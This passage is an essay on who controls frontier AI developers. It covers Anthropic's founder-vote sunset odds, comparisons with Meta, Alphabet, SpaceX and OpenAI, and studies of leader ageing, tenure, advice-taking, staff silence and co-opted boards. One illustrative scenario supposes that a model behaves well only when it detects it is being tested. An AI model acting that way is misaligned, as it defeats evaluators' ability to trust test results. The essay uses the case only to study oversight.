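The first term is the chance that no founders remain, the second that exactly one remains, and the third that exactly two do. The coefficients 7 and 21 are the numbers of ways to choose which one or two founders remain. The total is about 3% when *p* is 0.7, 23% when *p* is 0.5 and 65% when *p* is 0.3.

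If each founder has a 5% chance of leaving in any given year, *p* falls to 0.7 after about seven years, to 0.5 after thirteen or fourteen, and to 0.3 after twenty-three or twenty-four. Founder control would almost certainly survive until 2033, would have roughly a three-in-four chance of surviving until 2040, and would probably be over by 2050. Mowshowitz expects the sunset to come well after the date when Anthropic anticipates the "singularity", the point at which AI progress outruns human ability to follow it. If he is right, some or all of these seven people will hold the votes throughout the period that their company considers most dangerous.

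The 5% is only a guess. At that rate, all seven founders would stay for five years, as they have, only about one time in six. Either the true rate is lower or the founders tend to stay together, and there is good reason to suspect the latter. Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) recounts that Dario Amodei left OpenAI with six colleagues over disagreements about AI safety. Some of the founders had known one another for years before that, and two are siblings. The share sale will let them all cash in at about the same time. A plane crash, a criminal investigation or a catastrophe involving one of Anthropic's models could remove several at once.

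If these links are so strong that the seven founders either all stay or all leave, a *p* of 0.7 gives a 30% chance that founder control ends, ten times the figure for independent departures. A weaker link is more realistic. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a single event removes all seven, and lower the other risks so that each founder's overall chance of staying is still 70%. The chance that fewer than three remain then rises from 3% to about 11%. Links also make it more likely that all seven stay, with a 70% chance in the all-or-nothing case, against 8% if they decide separately. Anthropic should therefore expect either very little turnover or a great deal, and a succession plan that replaces founders one at a time would suit neither case.

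A quarrel is less likely to end founder control than the group's departure from OpenAI suggests. The colleagues who left OpenAI after a quarrel didn't have a majority of its votes. In Founder LLC, any four members can outvote the other three, so normally no more than three would have a reason to leave, and the remaining four would keep the 50.1%. The danger is that those four would agree with one another too much. If the group had split over whether to release a model, no one left in it would dissent the next time the question came up.

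### Meta, Alphabet, SpaceX and OpenAI

Zuckerberg controls about 61% of Meta's votes, mainly through Class B shares with extra voting rights, according to Mint's *Meta suspends plan to issue new shares to Mark Zuckerberg*. Anthropic's seven founders would also have about 61% if they all voted their own shares the same way as Class F, but none of them holds a majority alone, as Zuckerberg does.

In October 2026, Meta announced a plan to give every shareholder new shares without votes, which would have let Zuckerberg sell up to half of his stake over time and keep control. Investors, including California's teachers' pension fund, sued. They say the board gave in to undue pressure from him, and Meta has agreed not to issue the shares before or during the trial, which starts on 19 April 2027, according to CNA's *Meta pauses Class C share issuance amid shareholder lawsuit*. Meta dropped a similar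 plan in 2017, shortly before Zuckerberg was due to testify about it. Having to keep stock to keep votes is one of the few things that might weaken his control while he is alive, and he has now tried twice to avoid it.

Before its 2012 flotation, Meta, then called Facebook, warned investors that if Mark Zuckerberg died while he still controlled the company, control might pass to a person or entity of his choosing. A successor with no experience of AI could then choose the directors who oversee a frontier developer, and the other shareholders couldn't prevent it.

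Alphabet, Google's parent company, has the same kind of ten-vote shares, but its rules on death are stricter. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have together held about half of the votes in recent years, although neither has run the company since 2019. Under the charter Google adopted when it went public in 2004, a founder's shares lose their extra votes when he dies, or up to nine months later if he has arranged for the other founder to vote them. The delay gives the company some time to adjust, and no heir inherits control. The effect on Demis Hassabis at Google DeepMind is indirect, since Page and Brin choose the directors, who choose the executive he answers to.

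At SpaceX, which owns xAI, Elon Musk and other insiders hold shares with ten times the ordinary voting power, and Whitehead describes Musk's voting majority as clear. The company also uses exemptions that let it operate without an independent board. What happens to Musk's control after his death depends on who may hold those shares. Companies with two classes of shares often let family trusts keep the extra votes but remove them when the shares are sold to outsiders. If SpaceX does the same, its directors could have to choose the next head of xAI while Musk's heirs hold his extra votes.

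OpenAI is the exception, because Altman has no special votes to pass on. The OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors, though it owns only 26% of the company. A foundation can outlast any founder, so on paper this is the most durable of the five arrangements. Its weakness is that many of the same people sit on both the foundation's board and the company's, and many of them joined after Altman's return in 2023. Whitehead concludes that operational power is moving towards the chief executive. If Altman left, directors who have mostly known OpenAI under his leadership would still have the formal power to choose his successor.

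| Developer | Who has control | What happens on death or departure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Seven founders hold 50.1% of general votes; a trust elects four of seven directors | The other founders keep the 50.1% until fewer than three remain |
| Meta | Zuckerberg, with about 61% of votes | Control may pass to someone he has chosen |
| Alphabet | Page and Brin, with about half of the votes | Extra votes end at death or within nine months |
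| SpaceX | Musk, with a clear majority of votes | Depends on who may hold his ten-vote shares |
| OpenAI | A foundation that appoints and removes the directors | The foundation keeps its power |

### Should founders hold the votes?

Anthropic's case for founder control is based on what investors might do without it. The company has declined to build image and video generators, which would probably have sold well, to save computing power for research and safety. It also restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at cyberattacks, as The Straits Times notes. An investor who buys in at the expected valuation of $1.5 trillion has good reason to dislike such decisions. With only ordinary shares, the founders would start with about 23% of the Class A votes, and that figure would fall as they gave their stock away. A group of funds could elect three directors, support a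 takeover bid, and perhaps eventually gather the large majority needed to dissolve the trust. Class F makes all of this much harder, so for now the founders' voting share protects the trust from investors, as well as the founders themselves.

People usually cite OpenAI's 2023 crisis as evidence that a mission needs this protection. At the time, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and clients that the same thing couldn't happen at his company, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. The crisis shows how hard investors will push when a board puts their money at risk, but they were pushing to reinstate a chief executive whom the board no longer trusted. It is therefore a better argument for protecting directors from investors than for protecting founders. Anthropic's first draft, which had the trust but no founder share, was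 closer to the arrangement that argument supports.

Investors sometimes push for more safety than a founder wants. Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety, according to The Straits Times. Activist shareholders had tried for years to raise the issue at its annual meetings, and the company had resisted them. Extra votes protect whatever the founder wants, and at Meta that included resisting the shareholders' warning. A different share structure might not have changed much, though, because shareholder resolutions often don't bind a company even when they pass.

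Much of the wider case against founder control is financial. *Misalignment Under the Radar*, a 2024 paper written from the investors' side, argues that separating votes from ownership shields insiders from the people whose money they are using. It cites evidence that big institutions invest less in such companies, and an earlier analysis in which companies with both extra-vote shares and staggered boards returned less than the market. This financial evidence is a poor guide to safety, because a developer that holds back a dangerous model will also disappoint its shareholders, at least for a while. Low returns could therefore reflect either negligence or restraint. The argument about accountability is more relevant to safety, because someone who doesn't have to explain a decision may stop checking whether the explanation is any good.

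Special guardians also have a short and discouraging record. In a paper covered by Fortune (2026), the Harvard law professor Jesse Fried and his co-author Idan Reiter examine companies that gave a body other than their investors the power to override those investors for the sake of a mission. Fortune counts only three: the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. It describes the first as a spectacular failure and says the second has already melted down once. Three cases are weak evidence, but they do suggest that writing a guardian into the founding documents is easier than making the arrangement work. Founders could fairly answer that a mission is safer with people who believe in it than with a committee of strangers.

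That answer assumes that the mission won't change while the founders are in charge, but Anthropic's commitment to pause has already become looser under the same seven people. Some pension funds want time limits on extra votes, though the evidence on whether such limits help is mixed. Anthropic's sunset depends on how many founders remain, not how good their judgment is, so it would not take effect while all seven stayed, even if they stayed until 2060.

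## Does a leader's judgement worsen with age and time in office?

If Anthropic's seven founders stayed until 2060, they would be older, which changes how quickly and how well a person reasons. They would also have spent almost forty years in the same posts, which may change what they believe and whom they listen to. Age and time in office don't always go together, since a board can appoint a 64-year-old who has never held the post.

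Psychologists have studied ageing mostly by testing ordinary people, and business researchers have studied tenure mostly by looking at profits and share prices. A finding from either field applies to AI developers only if its cause would also affect safety decisions.

### What ageing does to the mind

Psychologists distinguish *fluid intelligence*, the ability to reason quickly about unfamiliar problems, from *crystallised intelligence*, the knowledge a person has built up. *When Does Cognitive Functioning Peak?* (Hartshorne and Germine, 2015) found a more complicated pattern than the one psychologists had long accepted, in which fluid intelligence peaks at about 20 and then falls. Hartshorne and Germine reanalysed decades-old scores from standard IQ and memory tests, which cover about 30 kinds of task, and then tested 48,537 people online.

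*The rise and fall of cognitive skills*, from MIT News, describes online tests in which each ability peaked at a different age. Raw processing speed peaked at 18 or 19. Short-term memory improved until about 25, levelled off, and began to drop at around 35. People were best at judging others' emotions in their forties or fifties, and their vocabulary peaked in their late sixties or early seventies. Hartshorne, one of the researchers, says there is probably no single age at which people are at their best on most things.

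A leader making a safety decision needs several of these abilities at once. She needs reasoning and memory to follow a 400-page report on a new kind of model, and experience and a feel for people to notice that a test manager sounds nervous about a result. Ageing might therefore change the kinds of mistakes she makes before it changes how many she makes.

*The Age of Reason* (Agarwal, Driscoll and colleagues, 2009) looked at real decisions, though only about borrowing. In one of its ten cases, a bank invites customers to move their credit card debt to a new card at a low interest rate. But repayments go towards the cheap debt first, so anything bought with the new card builds up interest at a high rate. The best plan is to buy nothing with it. About a third of customers did this from the start, and slightly more than a third never worked it out. Middle-aged customers did best.

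Averaged over the ten cases, borrowers made the fewest costly mistakes at about 53. Agarwal and colleagues explain the pattern by treating performance at age *t* as the sum of analytic ability, *A*(*t*), and experience, *E*(*t*). Analytic ability falls steadily. Experience grows, but each year adds less than the one before. Performance peaks when a year's gain in experience only just makes up for a year's loss in analytic ability:

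*E*′(*t*) = −*A*′(*t*)

The peak should therefore come earlier when experience helps little. In the card puzzle, which was new to almost everyone, customers did best at about 46. For interest on small-business credit cards, the best age was about 62. The estimate for the card puzzle has a standard error of nearly eight years, so its gap from the average could be chance. But judging a new kind of AI model is probably more like the card puzzle than like an ordinary loan, so if the pattern is real, the earlier peak should apply. Most heads of AI developers are in their early forties and haven't reached even that peak.

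These differences are also modest. A 75-year-old paid about $265 a year more than a 50-year-old on a loan secured against a house. The figures compare different people at one point in time, so some of the gap could reflect schooling or habits rather than age. Agarwal and colleagues doubt that these factors explain much of it, partly because they found the same pattern in data from ten years earlier.

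When psychologists include personality, the peak comes later. Gignac (2025), in *Worried about turning 60?*, describes a study that combined 16 traits, including reasoning, knowledge, conscientiousness and emotional stability. Overall functioning peaked between 55 and 60, began to decline at around 65, and fell faster after 75. The ability to resist cognitive biases may keep improving into the seventies or eighties, which would help a leader who has to hear bad news about a product. Giving reasoning speed more weight would produce an earlier peak, though.

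People also age very differently. *Timing of cognitive decline onset and life-course trajectories* pooled repeated tests of 14,389 adults from three long-running studies. On average, abilities such as attention and language began to decline in the early thirties and memory after 50, but individuals varied widely.

Later in life, illness is a bigger danger than gradual slowing. Agarwal and colleagues cite North American figures in which dementia affects 0.8% of people aged 60 to 64, 3.3% of those aged 70 to 74 and 12.8% of those aged 80 to 84. If all seven Anthropic founders were still voting in their early seventies, and each had the average risk for that age, the chance that at least one had dementia would be about 21%. In their early eighties, it would be about 62%. Wealthy, well-educated people probably have a lower risk, and the other six founders could outvote one who was impaired.

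A leader can't be relied on to step aside in time. Agarwal and colleagues say people fail to hand over their finances before they decline partly because they wrongly believe they will notice when it happens, and partly because outsiders struggle to tell when someone has declined too far.

### Are older chief executives more cautious?

An older chief executive might make an AI developer safer if leaders take fewer risks as they age, and there is some evidence that older chief executives are more cautious. In *CEO age and the riskiness of corporate policies*, Serfling (2014) found that companies with older chief executives had steadier share prices, spent less on research and development, and operated in more industries. Risk was lowest when the chief executive and the next most influential executive were both older, and highest when both were younger.

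However, this is caution with shareholders' money. Holding back a finished model is financially risky, so a leader who wants steady revenue has a reason to release on time. The research budget is just as ambiguous, because at an AI developer it pays for both more capable models and the tests and safeguards that make them safer.

It is also unclear how much of the caution comes from age. Serfling found that chief executives and their companies tend to have similar appetites for risk, so cautious companies may choose older leaders. *Aging at the Very Top* (Kecht, Lizzeri and Saidi, 2026) found that growing uncertainty and complexity in an industry can lead companies to appoint older, more broadly experienced people. According to Carrier Management (2026), the paper also notes that leaders in their sixties tend to run slower-growing, less innovative firms, but suggests their caution might be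 a rational response to those conditions.

Oversight may matter more than age. *How Does CEO Age Affect Firm Risk?* found that older chief executives spent less on research, in a way that served their companies badly. The pattern didn't appear in better-governed companies.

Older leaders may avoid what is unfamiliar rather than what is risky. In *CEO aging and the MNE internationalization portfolio* (2026), Li, Ng and colleagues studied 364 Japanese multinationals and found signs that ageing chief executives shifted their firms away from culturally distant countries, which are mentally demanding to manage, and towards countries with weak institutions, where experience and intuition help. Many investors would consider the second group riskier. An AI developer's newest dangers are unfamiliar almost by definition. A leader with this tendency might refuse to release an unfamiliar model, or might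 persuade himself that it was much like the last one.

### Five phases in office

The best-known theory of tenure comes from Hambrick and Fukutomi (1991), in *The seasons of a CEO's tenure*. They divide a chief executive's time in office into five phases:

1. *Response to mandate*: the new leader does what the board hired them to do.
2. *Experimentation*: they try other approaches.
3. *Selection of an enduring theme*: they settle on the approach that seems to work best.
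4. *Convergence*: they make small changes that reinforce it.
5. *Dysfunction*: they keep going after the approach, or their own interest in the job, has worn out.

Early on, the leader learns the job quickly, so performance improves. Later there is less to learn, and other changes work against performance. Success hardens the leader's beliefs, information comes from fewer and more familiar sources, and interest fades. In a passage quoted by Roberto (2023), Hambrick and Fukutomi wrote that "Job mastery gives way to boredom; exhilaration to fatigue; strategizing to habituation." They added that such executives may show few outward signs, because they have had years of practice at hiding them. A visitor would have found the imaginary Ruth Okell as competent as ever, even though after two decades she read only the two-page summary.

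Hambrick and Fukutomi proposed this model without testing it on data. Xueming Luo, Michelle Andrews and their collaborators later tested part of it using data from 365 American companies between 2000 and 2010. The longer a chief executive served, the stronger the company's relationship with its employees became, but its relationship with customers eventually weakened. The researchers attributed this to entrenched leaders relying more on people inside the company, according to Temple University's *CEOs tend to overstay their welcome, new study finds* (2014). They put the ideal tenure at 4.8 years, while the actual average was 7.6.

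The leader of an AI developer might lose touch with outsiders such as independent evaluators and critics with no stake in a release. But most warnings about a model start with employees, so a leader who is close to the staff may hear those warnings sooner. Losing touch with outsiders is worrying mainly if everyone inside the company has come to share the leader's assumptions.

### How soon does the decline begin?

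It seems to depend on how fast the industry changes. Henderson, Miller and Hambrick (2006), in *How quickly do CEOs become obsolete?*, followed 98 chief executives in branded foods, a fairly stable business, and 228 in computers. Food companies' performance improved as their leaders' tenure grew, and fell only under the few who stayed longer than 10 to 15 years. Computer companies performed best when a leader had just arrived, and then declined steadily.

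Henderson and colleagues argue that a chief executive takes office with a *paradigm*, a set of beliefs about how the business works, and changes it little afterwards. Within that paradigm she can still learn which actions produce which results, but only if the lessons stay true long enough to be useful. They did in the food industry, but in the computer industry the paradigm went out of date faster than she could learn.

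The timing of the decline matters for AI because it narrows the possible causes. Boredom takes time to develop, so it doesn't explain a decline that starts immediately. The likelier cause is that the world changes and what a leader knew when she was appointed becomes outdated. In *Adapt or Perish*, Guay, Taylor and Xiao (2014) reached a similar conclusion by looking at dismissals. Boards often dismiss chief executives who were successful earlier, and the evidence suggests that these leaders struggled to adapt when their industry changed.

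A much larger study, which Limbach describes in *CEO Tenure and Firm Value*, found a later turning point. It covered companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium-sized and small American companies, between 1992 and 2017, and measured each company's market value relative to the cost of its assets, including intangible ones such as research. On average, value rose with tenure for about 14 years and then fell. An earlier draft by Brochet, Limbach and colleagues (2019) put the average peak at 10 to 12 years, with peaks at 8.6 years in fast-changing industries and 13.8 in stable ones. Roberto gives the published figure for fast-changing industries as about 11 years. Because the estimated turning point moved by several years between versions of the paper, it is a rough guide at best.

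According to Limbach, firm value peaked earlier under older chief executives and specialists, but kept rising with tenure under younger ones. That counts in favour of the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who took over in their thirties.

The most direct challenge to the theory comes from *Effects of an advancing tenure on CEO cognitive complexity* (Graf-Vlachy, Bundy and Hambrick, 2020), which Hambrick, one of the theory's inventors, co-wrote. The study estimated the *cognitive complexity* of 684 chief executives from the language of their answers on quarterly calls with investors. Cognitive complexity is roughly how many sides of a question a person sees and how well they connect them. It rose substantially over a leader's time in office, with no turning point. The speed of change in the industry made only a modest difference.

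This is good evidence against the idea that long-serving leaders become simple-minded, but weaker evidence that they judge better. Someone who has defended a strategy for fifteen years may get very good at explaining why each new piece of evidence fits it, and those explanations could be highly complex. A leader can also reason carefully from a belief that is no longer true. For example, if she learned early on that models which behave well in tests behave well elsewhere, she might give a sophisticated but wrong explanation of why a suspicious result was an artefact of the test.

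The wider literature hasn't settled the question. *CEO tenure* (Darouichi, Kunisch and colleagues, 2021) reviewed research from management, accounting and finance, and found it inconclusive and sometimes contradictory. Some studies linked longer tenure to better performance, others to worse, and others to a rise followed by a fall. One reason is that researchers have variously used years in office as a proxy for skill, rigidity and power. *Long-tenured CEOs and firm performance* (Chikunda, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2025) found both benefits and drawbacks to long tenure in New Zealand. Directors may also show a rise and then a fall. *Zombie Board* (Huang and Hilary, 2018) found this pattern in the quality of company decisions on takeovers, financial reporting and executive pay as board tenure grew.

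### Why the leaders who last look good

Researchers can only study the tenth year of leaders who are still in office after nine. Boards dismiss many poor leaders before then, so dismissals alone make those who remain better than average. This effect, called *survivorship*, can completely hide a decline in judgement.

Comparing new leaders with long-serving ones can hide a decline in judgement if boards dismiss poor judges. Suppose 100 people become chief executive at the same time. Half are good judges, who make the right call 80% of the time, and half are poor judges, who do so 60% of the time, so the average is 70%. If boards dismiss a fifth of the remaining poor judges each year and no good ones leave, all 50 good judges but only about five poor ones remain after ten years. Even if every leader has got worse by five percentage points over that time, the average among those still in office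 is about 73%. A researcher who compared them with new leaders would wrongly conclude that judgement improves with tenure.

Real figures fit this pattern. *The five stages of CEO leadership*, by the executive search firm Spencer Stuart, found that only 26% of chief executives serve for more than a decade, but nearly 60% of those who do beat the stock market after that point, a larger share than at any earlier stage. Most of the others had left by then. Olson (2015), in *CEO-Firm Match Quality and Firm Performance*, found that leaders who went on to serve longer already had better stock returns, and thinks boards keep the people who suit the company. His results don't fit models in which long-serving leaders entrench themselves at shareholders' expense.

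The bias can also make long tenure look more harmful than it is, because a bigger company may hire away a successful chief executive while a weak one whom the board can't easily dismiss stays. Brochet and colleagues tried to allow for this and still found that company value rose and then fell over a chief executive's tenure. The fall began earlier at companies with more protection from takeovers, but companies with less protection showed a similar pattern. Difficulty removing a leader therefore seems to worsen the decline, but not to be its only cause.

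A leader's survival in office is less reassuring at a frontier AI developer. Zuckerberg and Elon Musk have stayed in office without having to satisfy a board that could easily dismiss them. Even where a board can act, it is more likely to dismiss a leader over lost revenue than over a reckless release that happened to cause no harm. Outsiders can therefore infer something about a chief executive's business skill and voting power from ten years in charge of an AI company, but very little about their skill at safety decisions.

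### Why profit is a poor measure of safety judgement

Low returns can reflect restraint as easily as negligence. Leaders also get little feedback on how well they judge the risk of rare disasters. A chief executive who sets the wrong price finds out within months, but a leader who accepts a 1-in-200 chance of disaster at each of twenty releases has about a 90% chance of getting through all twenty without one. A much more careful leader, who accepts only a 1-in-2,000 chance each time, has a 99% chance, so their records would probably look identical.

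In most of the research, performance rises with tenure at first because leaders learn from results. Leaders of AI developers get quick feedback on smaller failures, such as a filter that users get past within days, so they can learn to judge those. Disasters are rare, so leaders have hardly any results to learn from, and each uneventful release makes the next warning look a little more like a false alarm. Their judgement of catastrophic risk may therefore improve less early on than the business studies suggest, and their beliefs may harden just as much, though studies of profits cannot settle either point.

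Long-serving leaders may also make their own decline harder to see. Brochet and colleagues found that companies smoothed their reported earnings more as the chief executive's tenure grew, while the quality of their accounts rose and then fell. The researchers think leaders may be hiding that they contribute less than they used to. A safety report depends far more on judgement than a set of accounts does and follows far fewer agreed rules, so a leader who wanted a reassuring report could get one more easily.

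### What if powerful AI arrives within a few years?

Some people who expect powerful AI soon consider these concerns irrelevant. They argue that if the decisive releases come by 2030, the people who make them will mostly be in their forties, and a company that worries about who will be in charge in 2050 is wasting effort it could spend on testing. This objection is largely right about ageing, since dementia rates at 75 have almost no bearing on who should approve models over the next five years.

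Tenure can matter much sooner than age. The table shows when each leader reaches the turning points that Brochet, Limbach and their colleagues found, with the draft's 8.6 years rounded to nine.

| Leader | 9 years (fast-changing industries, draft) | 11 years (fast-changing industries, published) | 14 years (average company, published) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, SpaceX | 2011 | 2013 | 2016 |
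| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | 2013 | 2015 | 2018 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | 2019 | 2021 | 2024 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 2028 | 2030 | 2033 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 2030 | 2032 | 2035 |
| Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | 2032 | 2034 | 2037 |

Three of the six leaders have already passed all three marks, although Musk would share Liang's dates if his tenure were counted from xAI's founding. Value peaks at the turning point, so a leader just past it may still be much better than a newcomer, and younger leaders may not reach a turning point at all. Still, anyone who expects the most dangerous releases in the early 2030s can't assume that tenure effects will come too late to matter.

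Fast progress in AI may make a leader's judgement decline sooner. Henderson and colleagues suggest that a leader's beliefs go out of date because the industry changes, and that time in office matters only because those changes take time. If ten years' worth of change in AI research happens in three, what a chief executive learned in 2024 could mislead her by 2027. People who expect powerful AI soonest therefore have the most reason to worry about this kind of decline. This is an extrapolation from computer companies of twenty or more years ago, and leaders who work closely with their own researchers may keep up better than those companies' leaders did.

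Illness, accidents and scandals can also remove a leader at any age. Spencer Stuart's figure implies that roughly one chief executive in eight leaves each year. Founders probably leave less often, so this estimate uses the 5% a year assumed earlier for Anthropic's founders. If each of the six leaders in the table independently faced that risk, the chance that at least one would leave within three years would be about 60%. The chance for any particular company would be only 14%, but a developer doesn't know in advance whether its leader will be the one who leaves.

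Forecasts of powerful AI may also be wrong. Someone who is 80% sure it will arrive within five years should still plan for the other 20%, especially since naming and training a deputy costs little compared with a delayed training run. The leaders themselves may lengthen the wait. Altman has joined calls for slower development, and Amodei has delayed a model. If they and others slow the whole industry down, they will have more time to make models safe, but they will also be older and have spent longer in office when they make the hardest decisions.

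The objection also depends on the assumption that a leader's judgement will stop mattering once powerful AI arrives. It might, if powerful AI brings disaster or if AI systems take over most of the decisions. Otherwise people will still have to decide what the next model is allowed to do, and the same people will still hold the voting rights. If powerful AI arrives in 2030 and all goes well, Zuckerberg will be 46 and in control of a company that may be far more powerful than it is today, with no date by which he has to give up that control.

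## Why does a leader's poor judgement go unchallenged?

A leader with no set date for giving up control does less damage if somebody catches their mistakes. Suppose a tester at the imaginary developer Tarn suspects that the next model behaves well only when it can tell it is being tested. For her suspicion to stop the release, she has to tell her manager, the manager has to tell Tarn's leader, Ruth Okell, and Okell has to take it seriously. If Okell won't, a director has to hear about it and be willing to overrule or dismiss Okell. Any of these steps can fail, often without anyone behaving badly.

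### How power affects advice

Okell may hear the warning and give it too little weight. See, Morrison and colleagues (2011), in *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy*, measured how far people move towards advice after making a first guess:

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (adviser's answer − first answer)

Someone who guesses that a university charges $30,000 a year, hears $40,000 from an adviser and settles on $32,000 has given the advice a weight of 0.2. If she can't tell whether she or the adviser knows more, she should usually average the two estimates, giving the advice a weight of 0.5, because their errors partly cancel out.

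In one experiment, 254 adults guessed the value of the coins in three jars. Some then wrote about a time when they had power over others, some about a time when they lacked it, and a control group about their recent meals. Everyone then saw another person's answers, which were correct to the nearest dollar, and could revise their own. Those who had written about having power gave the advice a weight of 0.19, compared with 0.28 for those who had written about lacking it and 0.26 for the control group. They were also more confident in their first guesses, which were no more accurate than the other groups'.

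In another experiment, 126 students estimated tuition fees with advice from earlier participants, who were often wrong. Students with power gave the advice a weight of 0.19, and those without power gave it 0.25. The powerful group's final answers were off by about $10,000 on average and the other group's by about $8,700, though that gap could be chance (*p* = 0.086). There is stronger evidence that the powerful group used the advice poorly. Their average error was about $1,500 larger than if they had always averaged their own estimate with the advice, compared with $500 larger for the other group.

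The experiments depend on a writing exercise that is meant to make people feel powerful, and psychologists have had trouble replicating results from such methods. In *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues counted 70 close replications across the field, and only 17% succeeded. Lammers and colleagues think the power exercise works mainly when people can easily recall the memory they write about. See and colleagues also ran a survey, which avoids this problem. Co-workers rated 208 young professionals, and those who reported more power at work took slightly less advice. But a survey can't show that power was the cause, and none of the four studies involved a yes-or-no choice like whether to release a model.

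The effect is also smaller than it sounds. Suppose Okell puts the yearly risk of a disaster at 0.1% and her testers put it at 1.1%. With a weight of 0.25 on their estimate, she would move to 0.35%, and with a weight of 0.19, to 0.29%. Weighting both estimates equally would take her to 0.6%. Most of the shortfall from 0.6% comes from ordinary stubbornness, which a humbler successor would share. Giving leaders the advice before they form their own view might help more, since See and colleagues suggest that power may matter less in that case.

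### Hubris syndrome

In 2009, David Owen, a former British foreign secretary who trained as a doctor, and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson proposed a bolder idea, that holding power can bring on a personality disorder, which they called *hubris syndrome*. Its 14 symptoms include contempt for advice and a belief that only history or God can judge one's actions. A diagnosis requires at least three symptoms, including at least one of the five they considered unique to the syndrome. They looked at a century of American presidents and British prime ministers, and thought that George W. Bush, Margaret Thatcher and Tony Blair, among others, had it.

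The evidence for this is weak. Owen and Davidson worked from biographies and the public record, without examining anyone, and Owen had been one of Thatcher's political opponents. Other illnesses also make the evidence harder to interpret. Hektoen International recounts that Owen found hubristic traits in Theodore Roosevelt but thought Roosevelt also had bipolar disorder. In *Speech by the Rt Hon Lord Owen* (2010), Owen said that the syndrome tends to fade once a leader loses power, which would distinguish it from a lifelong trait. But he acknowledged that he and Davidson didn't know exactly how it relates to narcissistic personality disorder. Perhaps narcissists are good at winning office, and power merely lets them show their narcissism.

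Owen and Davidson's practical advice doesn't depend on the diagnosis. According to the British Psychological Society, they put more hope in term limits and accountability than in treatment, and thought that humour and a willingness to listen to advisers offer some protection.

### Why staff keep quiet

Some warnings may never reach Okell. In 2000, Elizabeth Morrison, who also worked on the advice experiments, and Frances Milliken described *organisational silence*, in which most people in an organisation know about a problem but hardly anyone tells those in charge. They traced it to managers who fear criticism and who believe that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that disagreement is unhealthy. Such managers centralise decisions, set up few ways for staff to report upwards and react badly to dissent. Employees talk to each other and conclude that speaking up is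 pointless or dangerous.

This theory was proposed without data. In 2003 Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees, and 85% said they had felt unable to raise a concern with their bosses at least once. The sample is small, and the figure doesn't show how often the concern was important or correct.

Bad news can get lost even when most people are willing to pass it on. If a warning must go through four people, each with an 80% chance of passing it up, it reaches the top only 41% of the time. At Tarn, where 29 of the last 30 warnings were false alarms, the tester knows that hers is probably another. If she speaks, she is certain to annoy somebody and has only a small chance of preventing a disaster, which might not have happened anyway. When Okell brushes warnings aside, staff bring her fewer, and she can easily mistake their silence for agreement.

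Employees of AI developers do voice concerns publicly, but it is easier to join a thousand others in calling for slower development than to tell a chief executive that her next product has failed a test. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that more than a thousand employees of the leading companies signed an open letter in July 2026 calling for slower development. One OpenAI researcher, Tomek Korbak, wrote publicly that he was unhappy with much of what the company did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

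### Directors who arrived after the leader

If staff can't change a leader's mind, the board is supposed to step in. In *Co-opted Boards*, Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014) examined whether directors are more lenient towards a chief executive who was already in office when they joined. They call these directors *co-opted* because the chief executive usually had some say in choosing them. In a sample of American companies from the S&P 1500 between 1996 and 2010, co-opted directors held 47% of board seats on average. By the usual definition, 69% of directors were independent, so many were both independent and co-opted.

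Boards are generally more likely to dismiss a chief executive after the company's shares have done badly. The table shows how strongly dismissals responded to share returns, where zero means no response.

| Share of co-opted directors | Response of dismissals to poor returns |
|---|---|
| Average (47%) | 1.33 |
| One standard deviation higher (79%) | 0.48 |
| All directors | 0.09 |

On a ten-person board, one standard deviation is about three seats, so having three more co-opted directors was associated with a drop of almost two-thirds in the board's response to failure. The proportion of independent directors made no detectable difference. Chief executives with more co-opted boards were also paid more and spent more on buildings and equipment. Independent directors who were on the board before the chief executive arrived, and so had usually helped hire him, monitored him more closely.

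Successful leaders stay longer and so collect more co-opted directors, which could produce some of this pattern without any leniency. Coles and colleagues found similar results after removing the effect of tenure. The results also broadly held when they used a 2002 change in stock exchange rules, which made some companies appoint new independent directors whether or not the chief executive wanted them. A bigger weakness is that they had to guess which departures were dismissals, and they counted every departure before the age of 60 and none after it. The study therefore can't show how boards treat leaders in their sixties and seventies, when age-related decline becomes more likely.

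By this definition, every other director is co-opted at an AI company whose founder has been chief executive from the start, as at Meta under Mark Zuckerberg and Anthropic under Dario Amodei. The measure probably overstates Amodei's influence, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, though the trust consults the chief executive when it chooses new trustees. Still, nobody on either board hired the chief executive, so neither company has the kind of director that Coles and colleagues found most watchful. OpenAI's board appointed Sam Altman in 2019, but many of its current directors joined after the failed attempt to remove him in 2023.

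Lenient directors can be beneficial. *The bright side of co‐opted boards* found that companies with more co-opted directors innovated more, apparently because their leaders could take risks without fearing for their jobs. A chief executive who holds back a finished model needs the same protection. The research also measures how boards react to a falling share price, which every director can see, whereas a reckless release may have no visible effect.

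### Sumner Redstone's last years in control

Directors are even less likely to act if they don't know that the leader is ill. Woodrow Wilson had a severe stroke in October 1919, and his wife and doctor hid how bad it was from Congress and the public for months. He remained president until March 1921. In the case of the American media owner Sumner Redstone, many people knew about his illness but couldn't agree what it meant.

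Redstone controlled about 80% of the votes at both Viacom and CBS through his family's cinema company, National Amusements, while owning only about a tenth of their shares. By 2015 he was 92, needed a feeding tube and could barely make himself understood, but he was still executive chairman of both companies. That November Manuela Herzer, a former companion, asked a Los Angeles court to find that he had lacked the mental capacity to remove her as his healthcare agent.

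Redstone's nurses, doctors and family saw his condition every day. Philippe Dauman, Viacom's chief executive, saw it from time to time, and told the court that Redstone had been attentive and opinionated when Dauman visited that autumn. Redstone gave up both chairmanships in February 2016, after a psychiatrist working for Herzer had examined him, but he kept the votes. In May the judge dismissed Herzer's case after watching a short recorded interview in which Redstone made clear that he wanted her out of his life. The dismissal settled who would make his medical decisions, but not whether he was fit to control two public companies.

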